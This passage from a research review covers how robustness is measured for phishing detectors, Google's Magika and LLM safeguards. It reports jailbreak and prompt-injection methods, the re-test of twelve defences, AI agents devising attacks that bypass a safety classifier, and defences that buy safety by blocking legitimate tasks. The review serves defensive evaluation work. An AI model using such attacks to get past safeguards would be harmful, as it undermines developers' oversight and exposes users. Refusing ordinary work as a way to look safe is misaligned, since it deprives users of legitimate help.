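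*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) assigns a cost to each change an attacker can make to a fake web page and finds the lowest-cost combination that gets past a detector. More accurate detectors did not typically have higher evasion costs, because the same few low-cost changes worked against all of them. Doubling the cost of changes to a page's surface raised the median evasion cost from 2 to 4, whatever the type of model. Blocking the lowest-cost changes made some pages impossible to disguise. For language models, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates the dollar cost of finding a reliable way around each model's safeguards, so a ranking can also score models by cost.

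### One system, tested with its owner's help

The full study depended on Google's cooperation. Gmail's team gave permission to test the live service, Magika's developers supplied the 1,130 test files, and Google's engineers installed the repair. But seven of the ten researchers had helped to build Magika, and the same group designed both the defence and the attacks on it. Many image defences tested by their own designers looked strong until outsiders tested them.

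Outsiders can only partly check this result. The researchers published the defence's code but not the training data, the deployed model or the secret key. They also did not report how many test messages an attacker would need to get past the repaired filter without using substitute models.

One case also cannot show how common such weaknesses are. Gmail was unusually exposed because its exact model was public, and few companies would let researchers publish an attack on a live service. The study is consistent with the claim that real attackers do not compute gradients, since the only known attackers were researchers. It also does not show whether scrambling would work on other tasks. File types differ in obvious ways, and the researchers suspect that scrambling could ruin accuracy where the patterns are subtler.

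The repair protects Gmail's private model but not the public version of Magika, which people were downloading more than a million times a month by November 2025, according to Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025). The announcement introduces a new version that recognises about twice as many file types. Both it and Google's *Magika* project page report speed and accuracy but give no figure for robustness. If someone uses the public model to route files in their own malware filter, attackers can still download an exact copy to practise on.

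## Twelve defences for language models, re-tested in 2025

A file classifier like Magika has one right answer for each input, so researchers can count its mistakes. A language model writes free text, and an attacker usually wants it to produce something its developer has forbidden or do something its user never asked for. For these attacks, researchers report the attack success rate (ASR) instead of robust accuracy. It is the share of attempts, or of targets, on which an attack achieves its goal. On a set of K harmful requests,

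$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{the attack succeeds on request } i\big]$$

Defenders want the attack success rate to be low. Like robust accuracy, it makes a defence look stronger than it is when the attack is weak, so the rate measured with any one attack is a lower bound on the rate the best attacker could achieve.

Most of the research is on two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answer that the model should refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker targets the user by hiding instructions in something the model reads on the user's behalf, such as an email, so that an AI agent forwards private files or deletes them.

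HarmBench, from 2024, is a widely used set of harmful requests, such as asking for help with building weapons or writing phishing emails, and includes a classifier that judges the answers. JailbreakBench, an open jailbreak benchmark from the same year, has five of RobustBench's eight creators among its authors. For prompt injection, many researchers use AgentDojo, which gives an agent office and travel tasks in a simulated environment and hides an attacker's instructions in the material the agent reads. A program can then check whether the agent did what the attacker wanted.

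### No perturbation budget

The paper that called the norm-bounded problem a "toy" is now titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It explains why these tests have no perturbation budget. For images, a budget keeps the correct label from changing. But a language model should not explain how to build a bomb, no matter how someone phrases the request, so almost any text counts as a possible attack. The exceptions are trivial, such as pasting in harmful text and asking the model to repeat it.

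Without a budget, researchers also lose a useful check on their attacks: an attack allowed unlimited changes to the input should always succeed. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) points out that this check doesn't work for language models. Automated attacks on them often fail even with no limit on the input, so researchers learn little about either the attack or the model from a failure.

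### The defences and their first tests

Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve published defences in October 2025. The 14 researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. They included Carlini and Tramèr, who had helped break many of the image defences.

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from the rest. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material, so that the model still follows it. RPO adds text that a program has optimised to make the model refuse known attacks.

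Three other defences train the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers is meant to stop jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign are meant to stop prompt injection. Four are separate filters that look for malicious text: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.

The last two defences rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails. MELON runs the agent once with the user's task and again with a harmless request to summarise in its place. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction to take it probably came from the outside material.

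Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. According to Nasr and colleagues, researchers now usually test such defences with a fixed list of old attack prompts, a general-purpose attack program not adapted to the defence, or both. The listed prompts worked on some earlier model when they were published, and developers have since had time to train against them. Nasr and colleagues consider this practice worse than the testing of image defences a decade earlier.

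### The adaptive re-test

Their own attacks all repeat a cycle of proposing inputs, scoring the results, keeping the best and trying to improve them. In one version, a language model proposes new inputs after seeing how earlier ones did, with up to 800 queries per scenario. In another, the attacking model is trained by trial and error and receives the section of the defence's paper that explains how the defence works. The third uses gradients, and in the fourth, people write the attacks.

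The table gives results on AgentDojo. All rows use Gemini 2.5 Pro except the last, MetaSecAlign, which is a modified version of Llama 3.3 70B. The second column is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
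| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| MetaSecAlign | 73% | 5% | 96% |

The other four defences did no better. On HarmBench, the trained attacker succeeded on 98% of requests against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. It beat StruQ in every case tested. Against Data Sentinel, it got the model to do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

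Giving the search details of the MELON defence raised the attack success rate on Llama 3.3 70B from 76% of scenarios to 95%.

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios when there was no defence. Testing a useless defence on this model with only the fixed attack would therefore have made it look perfectly secure.

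Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompt-based defences add no robustness. Their results for GPT-5 Mini don't quite fit that conclusion, because spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. The search ran only once per scenario and its results vary a lot between runs, so a repeat might show a smaller difference. Either way, one exception on one model is not enough to support the original claims.

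The twelve defences cover many techniques but are not a random sample. The AgentDojo tests used 80 scenarios. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence, so the figures cannot be used to rank the defences. They also left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any outside material. Injected text cannot change such a plan, so the attack would have failed in most of the scenarios. The re-test is strong evidence against defences that rely on recognising or resisting malicious text, but it provides little evidence about defences that restrict what an agent can do.

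### People against the search program

More than 500 people entered a contest to attack AgentDojo agents for $20,000 in prizes. Nasr and colleagues could compare their results with the search program's on 29 scenarios. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. However, this compares hundreds of people with one run of a program. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the program did.

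The contest's success rates were much lower when measured as the share of all submissions that succeeded. With prompt sandwiching on GPT-5 Mini at a low reasoning setting, the rate was 0.3%, so a developer could truthfully report that 99.7% of attacks failed. Yet if each submission had an independent 0.3% chance of success, 500 submissions would have a 78% chance of at least one success.

These shares are weak evidence of how well the defences work. On five of six models, submissions succeeded more often with PromptGuard than without it. On one of them, 23.8% succeeded with it and 9.3% without. A filter is unlikely to help attackers, so the difference probably comes from who took part in each challenge and what approach they took.

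### How the number of tries changes the score

If an attack works with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) distinguishes the success rate for one try, which papers usually mean by "attack success rate", from the rate for N tries, which matters more when an attacker can keep trying.

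The second rate does not follow from the first, because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose an attack has an average success rate of 1% over 100 requests. If its chance is 1% on each of them, 100 tries per request should break about 63. If it always works on one request and never on the others, 100 tries still break only one. Writing θ for the chance of success on a particular request, the rate at N tries is the average

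$$\text{ASR@}N = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\,1-(1-\theta)^N\,\big]$$

This never exceeds the result of applying the simple formula to the average chance. At an average of 1%, 100 independent tries therefore have at most a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and researchers have to measure how far below that the real figure is.

An attacker can benefit from repeating the same request, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test that repeated harmful requests several times without changing them. The measured success rate was 100% using a check that looked only for phrases of refusal, 50% using a language model that evaluated the content of the answers, and 42% in an informal human review.

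Trying variants of an attack has a similar effect. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the share of requests broken by at least one setting of an attack was 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the share broken by the best single setting, across two families of attacks and three models. AutoAttack avoids this underestimate by counting an image as broken if any of its attacks succeeds on it.

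### Who decides whether an attack worked

A program can check whether an agent sent an email, but deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement. Early papers searched the answer for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". Most now use a second language model as the judge, and the choice of judge can change the result. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B was the most vulnerable of seven models according to fixed rules, but Mistral 7B was the most vulnerable according to a judge that assessed the content. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports that changing the evaluation procedure moved one family of attacks from the top of a ranking to the bottom.

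Judges can also give particular defences inflated scores. Rando and colleagues describe a defence that filters a model's answers with a classifier similar to the judge. It blocks the answers that the judge would count as harmful, so it can score almost perfectly while letting through harmful answers that the judge would miss. Attackers can exploit a judge too, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

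In a conversation, the measured success rate also depends on which replies the judge reads. In *SEMA-Auto*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an existing attack called GOAT on Llama 3.1 8B. It succeeded on 5.0% of HarmBench requests when only the final reply counted, and on 66.7% when any of the first ten replies could count. The second rule is closer to what a real attacker cares about, since an attacker who gets a harmful answer halfway through still has it, but the first tests whether an attack can detect when it has succeeded.

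### Three critiques from 2025

Two papers from February 2025, one by Rando and colleagues and the other by Schwinn and colleagues, argued that research on language models was repeating the mistakes of research on images, and under harder conditions. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, March 2025) added measurements. All three papers argue that success has no clear definition and that results from different papers are hard to compare. Four people worked on both the Schwinn and Beyer papers, so the agreement is less independent than it looks.

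Beyer and colleagues show how much chance alone can change an attack's measured success rate. Most safety datasets contain 100 to 500 harmful requests, and some papers test on as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 42% to 58%. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many requests. Few papers report an interval, so readers may assume that a difference of five percentage points between two defences is real when it could be due to chance.

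Small choices in the test software can substantially change an attack's success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran one gradient attack, GCG, on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable settings for the text format, the numerical precision and the characters the attack could use, and its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the system message, which holds standing instructions for the model, reduced it to 47%. Beyer and colleagues also warn that a defence trained on requests similar to those in the test will look more robust than it is.

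Benchmark scores can also reflect a developer's policy as well as a model's robustness. Schwinn and colleagues give the example of HarmBench's copyright questions, which some models "fail" without any attack because their developers never trained them to withhold copyrighted text. Rando and colleagues add that developers change commercial models without notice. A later researcher may be unable to tell whether an attack stopped working because the model became more robust or because the developer added a filter for that attack.

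The proposed remedies differ more than the complaints do. Schwinn and colleagues want open models, shared leaderboards and simpler tests that need no judge. In one such test, researchers would train a model to keep a key secret unless it receives a hidden trigger, and then see whether an attack can find an input that releases the key. They would know that a successful input exists, which would restore the check they lost along with the perturbation budget.

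Beyer and colleagues want larger and more realistic datasets, with longer conversations and more languages. They also recommend reporting error margins, using a small set of requests for development and a separate full set for final results, and releasing new requests at regular intervals.

Rando and colleagues ask authors to state whether they are studying a real security weakness or a scientific question. An attack that exposes a clear danger is worth publishing even if nobody can measure the harm precisely, but a paper with scientific aims should use a problem with exact rules. This distinction makes the other proposals compatible, since a secret-key test would be good for comparing attack methods and a realistic dataset would be good for judging whether a product is safe.

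The main objection to simple tests, which Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge, is that researchers could make progress on an artificial task while real systems remain vulnerable. The same objection applied to images, where robustness to small pixel changes often did not carry over to attacks such as recolouring. People discovered that rewriting a harmful request in the past tense defeated many leading models, and automated attacks had missed this.

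Schwinn and colleagues also predicted that outsiders would seldom re-test defences for language models, because the work takes so much computation and manual effort. The re-test of twelve defences appeared eight months later, but many of the people who ran it worked at the largest AI companies, so the prediction may still hold for everyone else.

### Safety bought with refusals

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so this rate should be reported with a measure of how the model handles harmless requests, just as robust accuracy is reported with clean accuracy. For chatbots, the test is usually a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to stab a balloon so that it pops. Beyer and colleagues find that the best such sets are small and that the larger ones often contain requests a developer might reasonably want the model to refuse. They recommend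 wider use of CoCoNot, which has 1,306 suitable examples. These tests take little computation because they need only one answer per request.

For agents, robustness figures go with the share of ordinary tasks completed. In the twelve-defence re-test, PIGuard resisted the search attack best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the agent completed 39% of its tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it.

The tool filter, a defence supplied with AgentDojo, uses a language model to read the user's request before the agent starts and decide which tools, such as email or file deletion, the agent may use. In a test reported in *APEX* (2026), the filter lowered attack success from 17% to 0.2%, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 89% to 22%. Much of the apparent security came from blocking legitimate work, because an agent without the right tools can do little for either an attacker or a user.

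Two other papers from autumn 2026, *NOMOS* and *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, give results for the same filter and for spotlighting.

| Paper | Attack success, spotlighting | Attack success, tool filter | Harmless tasks completed, no defence | Harmless tasks completed, tool filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *APEX* | 0.2% | 0.2% | 89% | 22% |
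| *NOMOS* | 36.5% | 11.8% | 79% | 58% |
| *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* | 40.2% | 6.5% | 67% | 70% |

The filter reduces task completion by anywhere from 0 to 67 percentage points. *NOMOS* attributes the loss to the filter choosing tools once for the whole task, which can remove a tool the agent later needs. How often this happens presumably depends on which model chooses the tools. All three papers propose their own defences and include the filter for comparison, so nobody had much reason to make it work well. In the third paper, a classifier that detects injected text cut attack success to 7.9% but reduced task completion from 67% to 42%.

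Results for spotlighting vary just as much. The adaptive search of 2025 got past it in 99% of scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Against the fixed attacks in the first row, it gave the same protection as the filter with no apparent loss of usefulness, since the agent still completed 95% of its tasks.

*APEX* and *NOMOS* both propose checking each action before the agent takes it. *APEX* draws up a list of permitted actions from the user's request before the agent reads anything else, and *NOMOS* turns a written policy into automatic checks. Both report an attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo. The task completion rate fell by about two percentage points with *APEX* and about eight with *NOMOS*.

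*APEX* also stayed at zero under attacks designed to adapt to defences, while MELON's rate rose from 12.5% to 29.5% in the same test. These designs look more promising than filters because they don't depend on recognising malicious text. But their designers ran the tests themselves. The approach also doesn't suit some tasks. If a user asks an agent to do whatever an email says, a list drawn up beforehand cannot separate the sender's legitimate instructions from an attacker's.

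### Attack methods found by AI agents

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues considered gradient attacks on language models unreliable. Five months later, the Claude Opus 4.6 agents in *Claudini* had greatly improved them. The agents started with the code and results of 33 existing attacks, then wrote, tested and revised new ones in a loop.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that decides whether a message breaks a written safety policy. On 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that the agent had not seen, the best existing method got 19 past the safeguard (47.5%). The best methods from two separate runs got 30 and 32 past it (75% and 80%). Each was chosen from about 100 attempts by its score on those same 40 requests, which somewhat inflates its success rate, but the lead over the best existing method is still large.

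The other result bears on the dispute about simple tests, because it shows that progress on an artificial task can carry over to a real defence. The agent developed a second group of attacks on three small, unrelated models by trying only to make them produce a random string of ten tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. That task involves no harmful content and no judge, much as Schwinn and colleagues had recommended. The researchers then used the attacks for prompt injection against MetaSecAlign. The best one succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. However, the attacker in this test only had to make the model output one chosen word.

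These attacks need access to a model's parameters, so people can run them directly only on models they can download. The agent also depended heavily on earlier human work, and it did much worse when it started with only one of the 33 methods and internet access.

### Frontier models in October 2026

Feng and colleagues tested four models whose developers had trained them extensively to refuse harmful requests. They used eight attacks that need no training and three attacking models that learned by practising against the model they would later attack, but on requests from a different dataset. The table gives success rates for one try at each of 159 HarmBench requests.

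| Target | Best untrained attack | Best trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | 47.2% | 80.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 53.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.3% | 38.4% |

One untrained attack succeeded almost half the time against GPT-oss-120B, so Feng and colleagues' statement that all four models resisted every such attack is fair only for the other three. GPT-6 Astra, the newest of the four, did best in both columns, so models may be getting harder to attack. But testing it with only the untrained attacks would have underestimated its vulnerability by a factor of six.

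With ten tries per request, the best trained attack succeeded on 95.6% of requests against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 91.8% against GPT-5.4. If all requests had been equally difficult, a single-try success rate of 53.5% would have risen to more than 99.9% over ten tries, so some requests must have been much harder than others.

Training an attacker can also fail. One of the other trained attackers reached only 3.8% against GPT-6 Astra, so a low score can reflect a failed training run. Practising on a commercial model takes many suspicious conversations, which its developer might notice and block.

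### What developers report

Developers publish their own safety results in system cards or model cards. Nasr and colleagues cite xAI's 2025 card for Grok 4 as an example of testing with fixed sets of known attack prompts, the method that had made most of the twelve defences look secure. Large developers also have private test sets that are bigger than the public ones. According to Beyer and colleagues, some key results in OpenAI's 2024 work on deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about safety rules, would have been statistically inconclusive on the public datasets alone. Private tests can therefore be more precise, but outsiders cannot repeat them. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to fixed versions of their models for a guaranteed period, so that others can at least check a published score on the model that was tested.
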